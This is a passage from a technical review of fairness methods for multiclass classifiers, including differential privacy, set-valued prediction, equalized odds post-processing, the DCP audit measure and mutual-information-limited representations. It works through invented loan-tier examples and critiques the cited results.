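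The crime figures also stayed far from zero even though the target was exact parity, but much of that gap is probably noise. If Denis and colleagues split these data as they did the synthetic data, each test set had about 400 communities. With two groups of equal size, chance alone would then produce a gap of about 0.2 when summed over the seven classes.

A later round of tests used logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees, with ε set to values from 0 to 0.3. The measured gaps stayed close to the chosen ε. With three or more classes, the method produced smaller gaps than a competing method that reweights a trained model's outputs, at similar accuracy.

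### Adding privacy

The fitted shifts depend on personal records, including people's groups, so publishing a classifier could reveal something about an individual. Say, Denis and Pinot (2025), in *Fairness Meets Privacy*, combine the method with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the output. Take two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record. A private algorithm M satisfies

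P(M(D) ∈ V) ≤ eᵇ P(M(D′) ∈ V) + δ

for every set V of possible outputs. Here b is the privacy budget (usually written ε) and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With b = 0.46, swapping one person's record can make an outcome at most 1.58 times as likely, apart from δ.

Their algorithm, DP2DP, starts from class scores that already protect the privacy of the labeled data, then adds noise to the estimated group shares and to every step of the gradient descent that finds the Lagrange multipliers. Say and colleagues prove that the expected largest class gap is at most ε plus a term proportional to ln N/√N, which is only a logarithmic factor worse than the corresponding term for the original method.

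In synthetic tests with six classes and a budget of 0.46, the private classifier stayed close to the non-private one, even at p = 0.99. On Adult, with budgets of 0.5 and 1.0, it made fewer errors than earlier private methods at similar or smaller gaps. That comparison used the usual yes/no income question, so the evidence for three or more classes comes mostly from synthetic data.

The proof also does not cover the settings that Say and colleagues tested. The ln N/√N rate assumes N² steps of gradient descent, which is four million steps for the 2,000 unlabeled people in the synthetic runs. It also assumes a fixed step size, which could be no larger than 0.00002 at the smoothing level they chose. They took 100 steps, with sizes falling from 1 to 0.1.

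### Classifiers that return several classes

When classes are easy to confuse, a classifier can return a set of candidates, such as two or three possible diagnoses. In *Set to Be Fair*, Cohen, Denis and Hebiri (2026) define demographic parity for such classifiers by requiring each class to appear in the set at the same rate in every group. An error occurs when the set leaves out the true class. They also limit the average set size, because a set containing every class would never be wrong.

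The best classifier again has a simple form. Cohen and colleagues show that it includes class k for a person in group s whenever

pₖ(x) ≥ λ + γₖₛ/πₛ.

The threshold λ is the same for everyone and controls the average set size. The adjustment γₖₛ, which sums to zero over the groups, equalizes the rate of class k across groups. At λ = 0.25, both applicants above would get the set {refused, standard} without the adjustment. With the adjustment, using the same shifts as before, the applicant from A still gets that set, but the applicant from B gets {refused, small, standard}.

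Sets make the problem easier in one respect, because each class has its own threshold and only the limit on set size connects them. A single-answer classifier has to choose among the classes, so raising one class's score can move a person out of another class. Cohen and colleagues also offer a version that needs less computation, which starts from an unfair set-valued classifier and corrects it without a numerical solver. It is not optimal, but it has the same kind of guarantee on size and parity.

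If every class has the same rate in each group, the sets also have the same average size in each group. They may still contain the true class more often in one group than in another, which may matter more to a patient than the size of the set.

### Equal rates and poor choices

Dentcheva and Tian (2026), in *Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures*, return to Dwork and colleagues' objection that a lender can match the rates by choosing well in one group and badly in another. The class-shift rule makes the fewest errors possible when the scores are the true probabilities, but its fairness guarantee holds for any scores. If a model predicts repayment well for A and produces random numbers for B, the fitted shifts will still match the rates, and the lender will give premium loans to the right people in A and to arbitrary people in B.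 This is more likely to result from a poor model for a minority group, perhaps because the group has few records, than from bad intent.

Dentcheva and Tian's remedy is to penalize unequal errors during training instead of constraining the rates. They use coherent risk measures, which come from finance and summarize uncertain losses in a way that can give bad outcomes extra weight. For people in one true class, let r₁ and r₂ be the risks of misclassification in two groups that make up shares π₁ and π₂ of the class. The training objective for that class is

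π₁r₁ + π₂r₂ + κπ₁π₂|r₁ − r₂|,

with κ between 0 and 1. If the groups are equally large and the risks are 0.2 and 0.4, the average is 0.30 and the penalty adds up to 0.05. A second penalty of the same kind discourages unequal risks between classes. Because the comparison is among people with the same true class, the remedy is closer to equalized odds than to demographic parity. A lender who chose at random in B would have a high risk there and pay for it.

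Dentcheva and Tian also measured how evenly a classifier treats people within a group. They gave each person a benefit of 0 for a wrongful refusal, 1 for a correct decision and 2 for a wrongful approval, then computed an inequality index of these benefits. Their method lowered the within-group part of the index, compared with an ordinary support vector machine, by 3% to 6% on the Adult dataset and by 10% to 11% on public health insurance data. The methods that impose fairness constraints raised it slightly in every case, by less than 0.4% on the insurance data.

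These results support the remedy less strongly than they appear to. All the tests were yes/no tasks, and none included the class-shift method. The index depends on the kind of mistake as well as the number. If 20% of decisions in a group are wrong, the index is 0.125 when all the mistakes are refusals and 0.056 when they are all approvals, so a classifier can improve its score by approving more people. On the insurance data, where the index fell most, changing the penalty on differences between groups had almost no effect on the other fairness scores. Changing the penalty on differences between classes did affect them, but it could also change the mix of wrongful approvals and refusals.

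## Matching whole confusion matrices: multiclass equalized odds

Dentcheva and Tian's remedy compares how often a model is wrong about people who share a true class. Equalized odds also compares the kinds of mistakes it makes. Each row of a group's confusion matrix gives the probability of every predicted class for group members who share a true class, so the matrix shows both how often the model is wrong and how. Equalized odds holds when all groups have the same matrix.

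A yes/no matrix allows only one kind of mistake in each row, so two groups with equal correct rates in both rows have identical matrices. With four classes, a correct rate of 70% in a row leaves 30% of the people in that row to spread over three wrong classes, and a lender can spread them differently in each group. Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2025), in *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers*, use heart attacks to show why this difference can matter. A patient whose heart attack is mistaken for an anxiety attack may get no care, while one whose heart attack is mistaken for a stroke may get care only after a delay.

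### Which mistakes have to match

In *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, Putzel and Lee (2022) define three versions of the requirement. The table gives the number of equalities each version requires for two groups, and each additional group adds the same number.

| Version | What must be equal across groups | K classes | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term-by-term equalized odds | Every entry of the confusion matrix | K² | 16 |
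| Classwise equalized odds | For each class, the correct rate and the rate at which people from other classes wrongly end up in it | 2K | 8 |
| Equality of opportunity | For each class, the correct rate | K | 4 |

Only 12 of the 16 term-by-term equalities are independent. With two classes, all three versions are the same condition. This makes the name "equality of opportunity" a little misleading, because Hardt and colleagues' binary criterion of that name compares only people who merit the favorable outcome.

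Putzel and Lee recommend the term-by-term version for predicting when someone will reoffend, because predicting three years for someone who reoffends after one is a much worse mistake than predicting three years for someone who reoffends after two. They consider equality of opportunity sufficient for a college that sorts admitted students into regular admission, a scholarship and an honors program, because all the outcomes are good. However, wrongly missing out on the scholarship could still harm a student.

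The four-tier lender example shows what equality of opportunity can miss. Suppose each group is split evenly among the four true tiers. In the next table, which uses invented figures, the rows give the tier an applicant merits and the columns give the lender's decision, first for group A and then for group B.

| True tier | Refused | Small | Standard | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
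| Small | 0.3 / 0 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0 / 0.3 | 0 / 0 |
| Standard | 0 / 0 | 0.3 / 0 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 0 / 0.3 |
| Premium | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.7 / 0.7 |

The lender is right 70% of the time in every tier and both groups, so equality of opportunity holds. But when it misjudges someone who merits a small or standard loan, it places them one tier too low if they are in A and one tier too high if they are in B. The term-by-term version fails with gaps of 0.30. The classwise version also fails, because the lender wrongly refuses 10% of the applicants in A who merit some loan and none of those in B.

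A classifier can also pass the classwise test and fail the full one. The classwise test is the same as running every one-versus-rest audit, and the three-tier lender in the discussion of those audits passed them all even though its confusion matrices differed between the two groups.

Nor is the classwise version always the easier one to meet. Its second rate lumps together people from several true classes, so it depends on how common each class is. Two groups with identical confusion matrices but different mixes of true classes can fail it. This may be why Putzel and Lee found the classwise version the most costly to enforce on real data. (Their main text describes the second rate as the distribution of wrong predictions over the classes. The definition in the table comes from their appendix, and it is the one their method can use.)

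Grazioso and colleagues split the full requirement differently. Their diagonal equality is the same as Putzel and Lee's equality of opportunity. Off-diagonal equality covers each kind of mistake separately: for every true class j and every wrong class k, the probability of predicting k must be the same in all groups. Off-diagonal equality sounds like half of equalized odds but implies all of it. For any group a and true class j,

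P(Ŷ = j | G = a, Y = j) = 1 − Σₖ≠ⱼ P(Ŷ = k | G = a, Y = j).

If every term in the sum is the same in all groups, the correct rate on the left must be the same too.

The proof requires the error rates to be exactly equal across groups. If small gaps are allowed, the gaps in a row's K − 1 error rates can all have the same sign, and the gap in the correct rate is then their sum. In the lender's matrix, three gaps of 0.05 within one row can add up to a gap of 0.15 in the share of correct decisions. A developer who works with tolerances therefore has to check the diagonal as well.

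### Adjusting a black-box model

Putzel and Lee enforce these conditions by post-processing. Their five-step method extends one that Hardt and colleagues designed for yes/no classifiers, and it needs only the model's prediction, the true class and the group for each person.

1. Estimate each group's confusion matrix from people whose true class is known.
2. For each group, set up a table of unknown probabilities, giving the chance that someone with original prediction k will receive class i instead. Four classes and two groups make 32 unknowns.
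3. Write the new confusion matrix in terms of the unknowns: P(new = i | Y = j, G = a) = Σₖ P(new = i | Ŷ = k, G = a) · P(Ŷ = k | Y = j, G = a).
4. Find the probabilities that minimize the expected loss while meeting the chosen fairness condition. Both the loss and the conditions are linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly.
5. For each new person, draw a class at random with the probabilities found for their group and original prediction.

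The formula in step 3 assumes that the new class does not depend on the true class once the group and the original prediction are known. This holds for any black box, because the random draw uses only the group and the original prediction. Putzel and Lee worry that the assumption fails when the black box is weak, but a weak black box lowers accuracy without violating the assumption.

The random draw in step 5 is essential because always picking the likeliest class could reproduce the original predictions and their disparities. But the draw also means that two applicants with identical records can receive different tiers.

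A solution always exists, since drawing everyone's class from the same lottery makes all the matrices identical, but other solutions can keep more accuracy. Suppose the lender finds the right tier for 70% of applicants in A and 90% in B, whatever their true tier, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three tiers. The linear program has no information that could improve the decisions in A, so it has to make those in B worse. The best solution replaces about 31% of B's decisions with a tier drawn at random from all four, which lowers B's accuracy to 70%. Putzel and Lee's method doesn't use the scores, so it replaces decisions regardless of the model's confidence in them. Denis and colleagues' class shifts could at least target the decisions with the lowest confidence.

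Putzel and Lee ran the program 936 times on 117 synthetic data sets, each with three classes and 1,000 people. Results were worst when the original model was far less accurate for some groups. With three groups, severe bias of this kind lowered accuracy by 15 to 18 percentage points more than mild bias did. When the program minimized the overall error rate, 30% of the solutions stopped predicting at least one class, compared with only 0.2% when it gave every combination of group and true class equal weight.

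They then applied the term-by-term version, with the equal-weight loss, to random forests on four real data sets. The disparity in the table is the difference between the groups' confusion matrices, averaged over all entries. For "same data", they fitted and tested the adjustment on the same people. For "new data", they fitted it on 80% of the people and tested it on the rest.

| Data (people) | Accuracy: original | Same data | New data | Disparity: original | Same data | New data |
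|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam (22,406) | 88% | 88% | 83% | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Parkinson's (5,875) | 93% | 91% | 82% | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Cannabis use (1,885) | 74% | 71% | 61% | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Obesity (1,490) | 78% | 73% | 41% | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

On new data, the adjustment made three of the four classifiers less fair as well as less accurate. Putzel and Lee attribute this to small samples and conclude that the method suits large data sets with few classes and groups. Sampling error is probably not the whole explanation. For obesity, which has five classes, the program fitted 50 probabilities to about 1,190 people. Errors in the estimated frequencies should lower accuracy by a few points, but it fell by 32. Accuracy fell by five points even on the bar exam data, where only 18 probabilities were fitted to almost 18,000 people.

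### Training under the full constraints

A developer who can retrain the model can instead use generalized exponentiated gradient (GEG), which Boubekraoui and colleagues published in March 2026. GEG extends Agarwal and colleagues' method for yes/no classifiers. For every pair of true and predicted class, GEG compares each group's rate with the overall rate. Each comparison gives two inequalities, one for a rate that is too high and one for a rate that is too low. Two groups and K classes make 4K² inequalities, or 64 for the four-tier lender.

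The method works like a repeated game between a learner, who trains classifiers, and an auditor, who sets a penalty for breaking each inequality. Each round goes as follows:

1. The learner scores every class for every training example. The true class starts at +1 and the others at −1, and the current penalties then raise or lower each score.
2. The learner relabels each example with its highest-scoring class, provided that score is positive, and gives examples with larger scores more weight.
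3. The learner trains an ordinary classifier, such as logistic regression, on the relabeled data.
4. The auditor measures how far this classifier breaks each inequality and raises the penalties on the worst violations.

The final classifier is a mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds, so its predictions are partly random, as in Putzel and Lee's method. Boubekraoui and colleagues prove that after T rounds the mixture's gap from the best trade-off is at most a term proportional to 1/√T plus a term τ, which accounts for the learner's shortfall in each round.

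With three or more classes, τ may not be small. The scores in step 1 can make one wrong class much worse than another, but step 2 keeps only the best class and a single weight, so the learner treats all other classes as equally bad. With two classes, step 2 loses no information because there is only one alternative to the best class.

Boubekraoui and colleagues tested GEG with logistic regression on seven multiclass data sets, using ten-fold cross-validation. The table gives results for the version trained for equalized odds. The gap is the largest difference between two groups in the rate of correct predictions for any class.

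| Data | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraception | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Crime | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Drug use | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Law school | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Obesity | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Parkinson's | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Wine | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.46 |

The gap shrank on all seven data sets with little loss of accuracy, though it stayed above 0.3 on three of them. The gap was smallest for wine, but that classifier barely distinguished between the grades. Its average correct rate over the four grades was 27%, against 25% for a classifier that ignores the wine entirely and so has no gap. Giving every wine the most common grade, which about 45% of them have, would be nearly as accurate overall.

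GEG constrains every entry of the confusion matrix, but none of the three fairness scores in the evaluation measures each type of mistake separately. The first compares correct rates, the second compares overall prediction rates, and the third averages the differences in one-versus-rest true and false positive rates. The lender who places A's applicants too low and B's too high would score zero on the first. The results therefore show that GEG narrows differences in correct rates, but not whether it makes the full matrices match.

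Boubekraoui and colleagues also trained one version for demographic parity and another for both conditions together. The combined version had a smaller gap in correct rates than the equalized odds version on five of the seven data sets, though most of these differences are within the variation between folds. The equalized odds version had a smaller gap than DEMV, a method that resamples the training data, on five data sets and a larger gap on the crime and drug use data sets.

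Putzel and Lee's method did far worse in the same tests. On the contraception data, it raised the gap from 0.22 to 0.69 and cut accuracy from 61% to 38%. Assigning classes at random, with the same probabilities in both groups, would bring the gap close to zero, so the equalized odds requirement can hardly explain a gap of 0.69. A fault in the implementation, or in how the researchers applied it, seems more likely and would also help explain the large losses that Putzel and Lee themselves reported.

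### Counting the people treated differently

A largest gap of 0.30 describes one entry in a matrix. Sabato and colleagues instead measure the share of the population that a classifier treats differently from a common standard. They call this share disparate conditional prediction (DCP). *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification* (Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov, 2022), an earlier and longer version of the work, calls it "unfairness".

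For each true class, imagine a baseline b that gives the probability of every predicted class and is the same for all groups. The classifier follows the baseline for most people in a group and departs from it for a share η, whom it can treat in any way at all. The baseline can account for the remaining 1 − η only if (1 − η) · b(k) is no larger than the group's actual rate for each predicted class k. The smallest possible share of departures in group a is therefore

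ηₐ = 1 − minₖ [ P(Ŷ = k | G = a, Y = j) / b(k) ],

where the minimum runs over the classes with b(k) above zero. Nobody observes the baseline, so Sabato and colleagues choose the one that makes the total as small as possible:

DCP = Σⱼ min over b of Σₐ P(G = a, Y = j) · ηₐ.

The four-tier lender treats A and B alike when they merit refusal or a premium loan, so those rows add nothing to the DCP. Among applicants who merit a small loan, it refuses 30% of those in A and gives a standard loan to 30% of those in B. The best baseline always gives the right tier, so the departures are the 30% of applicants in each group who are misjudged. A's row would be a worse baseline because it includes refusals, which B's row does not, so every B applicant in this row would count as a departure. The same holds for applicants who merit a standard loan. These two tiers contain half of the applicants, so the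 DCP is 0.5 × 0.30 = 15%.

If an auditor merges mistakes they consider equivalent, DCP can fall but never rise. Treating all the lender's mistakes as equivalent lowers it from 15% to zero.

For yes/no classifiers, DCP is easy to compute because the best baseline rate is always 0, 1 or the rate of one of the groups. With more classes, the baseline's entries must add up to one, and no efficient exact method is known. Sabato and colleagues therefore calculate two bounds.

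The lower bound treats each predicted class as a separate yes/no problem, finds the best baseline rate for it, and keeps the largest result for each true class. For the lender this gives 7.5%, half the true value. DCP is a minimum over baselines, so any baseline gives an upper bound. To find a tight one, the algorithm starts from a guess, replaces the curved formula for η with straight-line approximations, solves the resulting linear program and moves toward its solution. It repeats the last three steps until the bound stops falling. In experiments on several data sets, the two bounds were usually close.

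DCP has a clear meaning, but it can be low even when doctors wrongly diagnose a rare disease twice as often in one group as in another. Sabato and colleagues overstate the measure when they write that it would be high in that case. Suppose doctors wrongly diagnose 1% of healthy people in one group and 2% in a second group of equal size. A baseline rate of 1% accounts for all the diagnoses except those of about 1% of the second group, so the DCP is about 0.5%. Mistakes that affect only people with the disease count for even less, because a true class that makes up 1% of the population can add at most 0.01 to the DCP.

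Sabato and colleagues also state that an error in the estimated probabilities changes DCP by at most the size of that error, but a small example contradicts this. Suppose nearly all applicants in 50 equally large states merit a loan, and a lender wrongly refuses 1% of those who do in each state, so DCP is zero. If an unlucky sample from one state contains no refusals, the estimates are wrong for about 0.02% of the population, but the estimated DCP rises to almost 1%.

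### Auditing from published totals

An outside auditor may have no individual records. Sabato and colleagues describe a health insurer that uses a secret method to label customers as at risk of diabetes. The insurer publishes only how many people it labels in each state, and the government publishes how many have diabetes. These totals limit what the confusion matrices can be, because each state's matrix must turn the true mix of classes in that state into the published mix of predictions.

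One worked example has two equally large regions. In the left region, 30% of people are truly positive and the classifier labels 50% positive. In the right region, both figures are 70%. The lowest error rate consistent with these figures is 10%. To achieve it, the classifier must be perfect on the right, and on the left it must label every true positive and 2/7 of the negatives as positive. This violates equalized odds, and the DCP is also 10%.

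If the classifier satisfies equalized odds, the same confusion matrix must fit both regions. The only matrix that does has a false positive rate of 35%, a true positive rate of 85% and an error rate of 25%. An auditor who learns that the classifier is right more than 75% of the time can therefore conclude, without seeing any predictions, that it violates equalized odds.

More groups make the totals more informative. With K classes, each group supplies K − 1 independent equations, while a shared confusion matrix has K(K − 1) unknowns. Fifty states and four classes give 150 equations for 12 unknowns, so an unfair classifier will rarely produce totals that a fair one could have produced. If no shared matrix fits and the published figures are correct, the classifier violates equalized odds, whatever its accuracy.

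Sabato and colleagues measure the violation by searching all the matrices that fit the totals for the smallest combination of DCP and error, which they call the discrepancy. For yes/no classifiers, they can find the exact minimum. With more classes, they again compute a lower bound using the yes/no method and an upper bound using a local search. Only the lower bound is evidence against the classifier. The upper bound is the discrepancy the classifier would have if the unseen details were as favorable as the search could make them.

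### When demographic parity and equalized odds can both hold

If the true classes are distributed differently in two groups, a yes/no classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if its predictions are unrelated to the truth. Grazioso and colleagues prove that with three or more classes, a classifier can satisfy both even when its predictions are related to the truth.

Under equalized odds, all groups share one matrix M, with entries P(Ŷ = k | Y = j). A group's mix of predictions is then M times its mix of true classes. Let p_A and p_B be the two groups' true mixes. Demographic parity requires M p_A = M p_B, which is the same as

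M(p_A − p_B) = 0.

With two classes, the difference p_A − p_B has the form (d, −d), since both mixes add up to one. M can turn it into zero only if it treats both true classes identically, which makes the predictions useless. With K > 2 classes, M can erase the difference between the groups while its predictions still depend on the true class. Grazioso and colleagues state the condition in terms of the rank of M, the number of independent directions it preserves. The two criteria can coexist in an informative classifier exactly when M has rank between 2 and K − 1 and sends every group's difference from the overall mix to zero.

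In the following invented example, the groups differ only in how many applicants merit standard and premium loans, and the lender cannot tell these two kinds of applicant apart.

| True tier | Share of A | Share of B | Refused | Small | Standard | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Small | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
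| Premium | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The lender uses the same four rows of probabilities for both groups, so equalized odds holds. Demographic parity holds too, because in each group the lender refuses 30% of applicants and gives 34% a small loan, 24% a standard loan and 12% a premium loan. The decisions still carry information, since the lender decides correctly for 90% of the applicants who merit refusal or a small loan. But 70% of those who merit a premium loan get something worse, and they are three times as common in B as in A. Overall, the lender decides correctly for 75% of applicants in A and 69% in B.

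Grazioso and colleagues expect this to happen very rarely by chance, because each group's mix of true outcomes comes from the population, while the confusion matrix depends on the model, its settings and the random seed. A developer could cause it deliberately by building a classifier that ignores the distinction on which the groups differ. The version of GEG that trains for both conditions encourages this. If the groups have different mixes of true outcomes, it can meet both conditions exactly only by blurring that difference or by making predictions unrelated to the truth.

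## Limiting mutual information in a representation: Gupta and colleagues

The methods so far mostly correct one classifier for one task. But a lender may use the same data in one model that assigns loan tiers and another that sets credit limits, and a marketing partner may use it in a third that decides whom to contact. Correcting the first model does not correct the other two. The lender could instead replace each record X with a representation Z, a vector of numbers that a trained encoder computes from the record, and share only Z. If Z contains little information about the group, no model that uses only Z can give the groups very different outcomes, even if its developer wants to discriminate.

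In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021) limit the mutual information I(Z; G) between the representation Z and the group G, and prove that this limits the demographic parity gap of every decision made from Z. Earlier researchers had penalized the same quantity without proving how it controls the gap.

### The theorem for yes/no decisions

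Let Δ be the difference between two groups' rates of yes decisions, and let π be one group's share of the population. The theorem is

I(Z; G) ≥ g(π, Δ),

where g is zero at Δ = 0 and increases with Δ. For small gaps it is close to ½π(1 − π)Δ². A cap on I(Z; G) therefore caps Δ.

The main theorem applies to any type of model, but it assumes two outcomes and two groups. An appendix extends it to more groups. The theorem also assumes that the decision depends only on Z and on randomness unrelated to the group, so it does not cover a marketing partner who adds postcodes from another source.

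The published bound is looser than necessary. The proof bounds Δ by the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' distributions of Z, but half that sum, the total variation, also bounds Δ. Replacing Δ with 2Δ in g tightens the bound and lets the lender allow about four times as much information for the same guarantee.

### Any number of classes

The guarantee extends to K classes in four steps, shown here for two equally large groups.

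1. Processing cannot add information. If the prediction depends only on Z, then I(Ŷ; G) ≤ I(Z; G).
2. As in the earlier calculation for the lender, I(Ŷ; G) is the average divergence of the groups' class distributions, P_A and P_B, from the pooled distribution M halfway between them. The full name is Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL(P_A‖M) and KL(P_B‖M).
3. Pinsker's inequality states that KL(P‖Q) ≥ 2TV(P, Q)². Since M is halfway, the TV from either group to M is half the TV between the groups, so each divergence is at least ½TV(P_A, P_B)².
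4. The average of the two divergences is then also at least ½TV(P_A, P_B)², which gives

TV(P_A, P_B) ≤ √(2 I(Ŷ; G)) ≤ √(2 I(Z; G)).

The number of classes does not appear in the bound. For the four-tier lender, mutual information of 0.022 nats gives an upper bound of 0.21 on the total variation, which is actually 0.20.

The bound is not always so close to the TV. Suppose a lender refuses everyone in group B and 98% of group A, and gives the other 2% of A a premium loan. The TV is 0.02, but the MI is 0.007 nats, which gives a bound of 0.12.

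The yes/no theorem also leads to this conclusion, because TV is the largest gap on any combination of classes, and "the applicant gets one of these tiers" is a yes/no decision made from Z. In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) use similar reasoning to extend a yes/no guarantee to the largest class gap.

The bound depends on group sizes. For two groups with shares π_A and π_B, the same derivation gives TV ≤ √(I(Z; G) / (2π_Aπ_B)). If B makes up a tenth of the applicants, a cap of 0.022 nats guarantees a TV of at most 0.35, compared with 0.21 for equal groups. Even with equal groups, guaranteeing a TV of at most 0.05 requires a cap as low as 0.00125 nats, and a cap above 0.5 nats guarantees nothing because the bound exceeds 1, the maximum possible TV.

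### Equalized odds needs a different limit

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, point out that a representation with no information about the group can still allow the worst possible violation of equalized odds. Suppose half of each group merits a small loan and half a standard loan. Let Z be 1 for people in group A who merit a standard loan and people in group B who merit a small loan, and 0 for everyone else. Half of each group has a 1, so I(Z; G) = 0 and every decision made from Z satisfies demographic parity. But if the lender gives a standard loan to everyone with a 1 and a small loan to everyone else, it is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B.

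This example also counts against Gupta and colleagues' claim that limiting mutual information rules out choosing qualified people from one group and random people from the other, which demographic parity has long been criticized for allowing. The limit stops a lender from using Z to tell the groups apart, but an encoder can still describe one group well and the other badly.

Equalized odds requires a limit on I(Z; G | Y), which is 0.693 nats in the example, the highest possible value for two groups. The four-step derivation works within each true class. If the groups are equally large in class j, then

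TV in class j ≤ √(2 I(Z; G | Y) / P(Y = j)).

The bound is therefore weak for rare classes. With a conditional MI of 0.0055 nats, the bound is 0.21 for a class that contains a quarter of the applicants but exceeds 1 for a class that contains 1% of them. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) proves a similar square-root bound on the dependence averaged over all true classes.

Limiting I(Z; G | Y) also requires knowing Y when training the encoder, which is impossible if later users choose their own tasks. Shen and colleagues partly address this problem by proving that a representation comes close to satisfying equalized odds if it hides the group and predicts the target well. However, the more strongly the target depends on the group, the less any representation can do both. Gupta and colleagues left equalized odds to future work.

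### Estimating information in a continuous vector

For four tiers, an analyst can compute MI by counting. Gupta's representations are vectors of eight real numbers, and hardly any two people have the same vector. Counting would treat each vector as unique to one person, and therefore to one group, and give the maximum MI regardless of the true value. Computing MI correctly requires the probability density of Z within each group, which depends on the unknown distribution of the records.

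Many developers instead train a second network, called an adversary, to predict the group from Z, and train the encoder to make those predictions fail. This gives only a lower bound on the information, because a better adversary might succeed.

Gupta and colleagues start from an identity. The encoder computes Z from X and random noise, so Z cannot contain anything about the group that X does not. It follows that

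I(Z; G) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | G).

The first term is all the information Z contains about the record, and the second is the information Z contains about the record once the group is known. Combining an upper bound on the first with a lower bound on the second gives an upper bound on I(Z; G).

The upper bound is simple to compute. For each record, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every coordinate of Z, then draws the coordinate from that normal distribution. I(Z; X) is at most the average over people of

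R = ½ Σ (σ² + μ² − 1 − ln σ²),

summed over the coordinates. R is zero if every coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for everyone, in which case Z reveals nothing. (The published formula has (σ + μ)² in place of σ² + μ².)

The lower bound uses contrastive estimation, which works like a police lineup. Take one person's record xᵢ and the representations of M people from the same group, including that person's own zᵢ. A trained network gives each representation a positive score s for how well it matches the record, and the estimate is the average over people of

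C = ln [ s(zᵢ, xᵢ) / ( (1/M) Σⱼ s(zⱼ, xᵢ) ) ].

C is zero if the scores don't help to find the right representation, and ln M if they identify it perfectly, or about 4.6 nats for a lineup of 100. Everyone in the lineup belongs to the same group, so knowing the group doesn't help, and C measures only what Z reveals about the rest of the record.

Some ceiling of this kind is unavoidable. McAllester and Stratos prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) that no method that works for every distribution can reliably certify a lower bound much above ln N from N samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates this in terms of sample size, which must grow exponentially with the information, so certifying 10 nats takes roughly 22,000 people. Here the ceiling errs on the safe side, because if C is too low, the estimate of I(Z;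 G) is too high, and the penalty falls partly on information unrelated to the group.

### The training loss

The full loss, which Gupta and colleagues call the Fair Contrastive Representation Learner (FCRL), is

loss = prediction error + β (R − λC).

The prediction error is the cross-entropy of a network that predicts Y from both Z and the group. If the network saw only Z, and members of A were refused more often, the encoder could improve predictions by storing the group in Z. Giving the network the group directly removes this benefit. In tests on Adult, this version lost much less accuracy as the parity gap shrank than a version that predicted Y from Z alone.

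The weight β sets how much accuracy the developer gives up for parity. The weight λ should be 1 if R − λC is to bound I(Z; G), but Gupta and colleagues found that 2 worked better and used it in their main experiments. Suppose Z has 3.0 nats of information about the record, 2.9 of which remain once the group is known. Then I(Z; G) is 0.1, but with λ = 2 and perfect estimates the bracket comes to −2.8. The theorem still holds for the representation's true information, but the loss no longer shows what that is. (The pseudocode in the appendix also reverses the signs of R and C, so developers should follow the formula.)

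### Results

Gupta and colleagues tested FCRL on two yes/no tasks. The first was the usual income prediction task on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The second was predicting an index of ten-year survival from the Heritage Health records of about 51,000 patients, with age, split into nine groups, as the sensitive attribute. For each representation, they trained new classifiers five times and recorded the average accuracy and the largest parity gap.

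Each method produced many representations, some more accurate and some fairer. The score in the table is the share of achievable combinations of accuracy and parity gap that a method's representations cover, with a maximum of 1. CVIB reconstructs the record from Z and the group. MIFR combines an adversary with a loose upper bound on the information, and the last three methods rely on adversaries.

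| Method | Adult, neural network | Adult, random forest | Health, neural network | Health, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCRL | 0.307 | 0.303 | 0.319 | 0.310 |
| MIFR | 0.251 | 0.231 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| CVIB | 0.182 | 0.166 | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| LAFTR | 0.155 | 0.089 | – | – |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 0.144 | 0.110 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.156 | 0.067 |

LAFTR handles only two groups. FCRL also came first with the three other types of classifier tested. The score favors methods with more versions to choose from, and the researchers trained 30 versions of FCRL but only 10 each of LAFTR and MaxEnt-ARL. This difference cannot explain the low scores of Adversarial Forgetting, which had 90 versions.

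The adversarial methods did worst with random forests on Adult, and a further test suggests why. A network of the same design as the adversary could not predict sex from the MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting representations. A network of that design predicted sex easily after the researchers rescaled each coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a routine step before training a classifier. The original representations therefore still contained information about sex, but in a form the adversary could not use.

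Adjusting FCRL also takes less computation than retraining it. Training 30 versions from scratch took 6,000 passes through the data, while changing β in small steps and continuing from the previous version took 780 and gave equally good results. None of the tests had three or more outcomes, so only the mathematics supports the multiclass guarantee.

### When the estimate is too low

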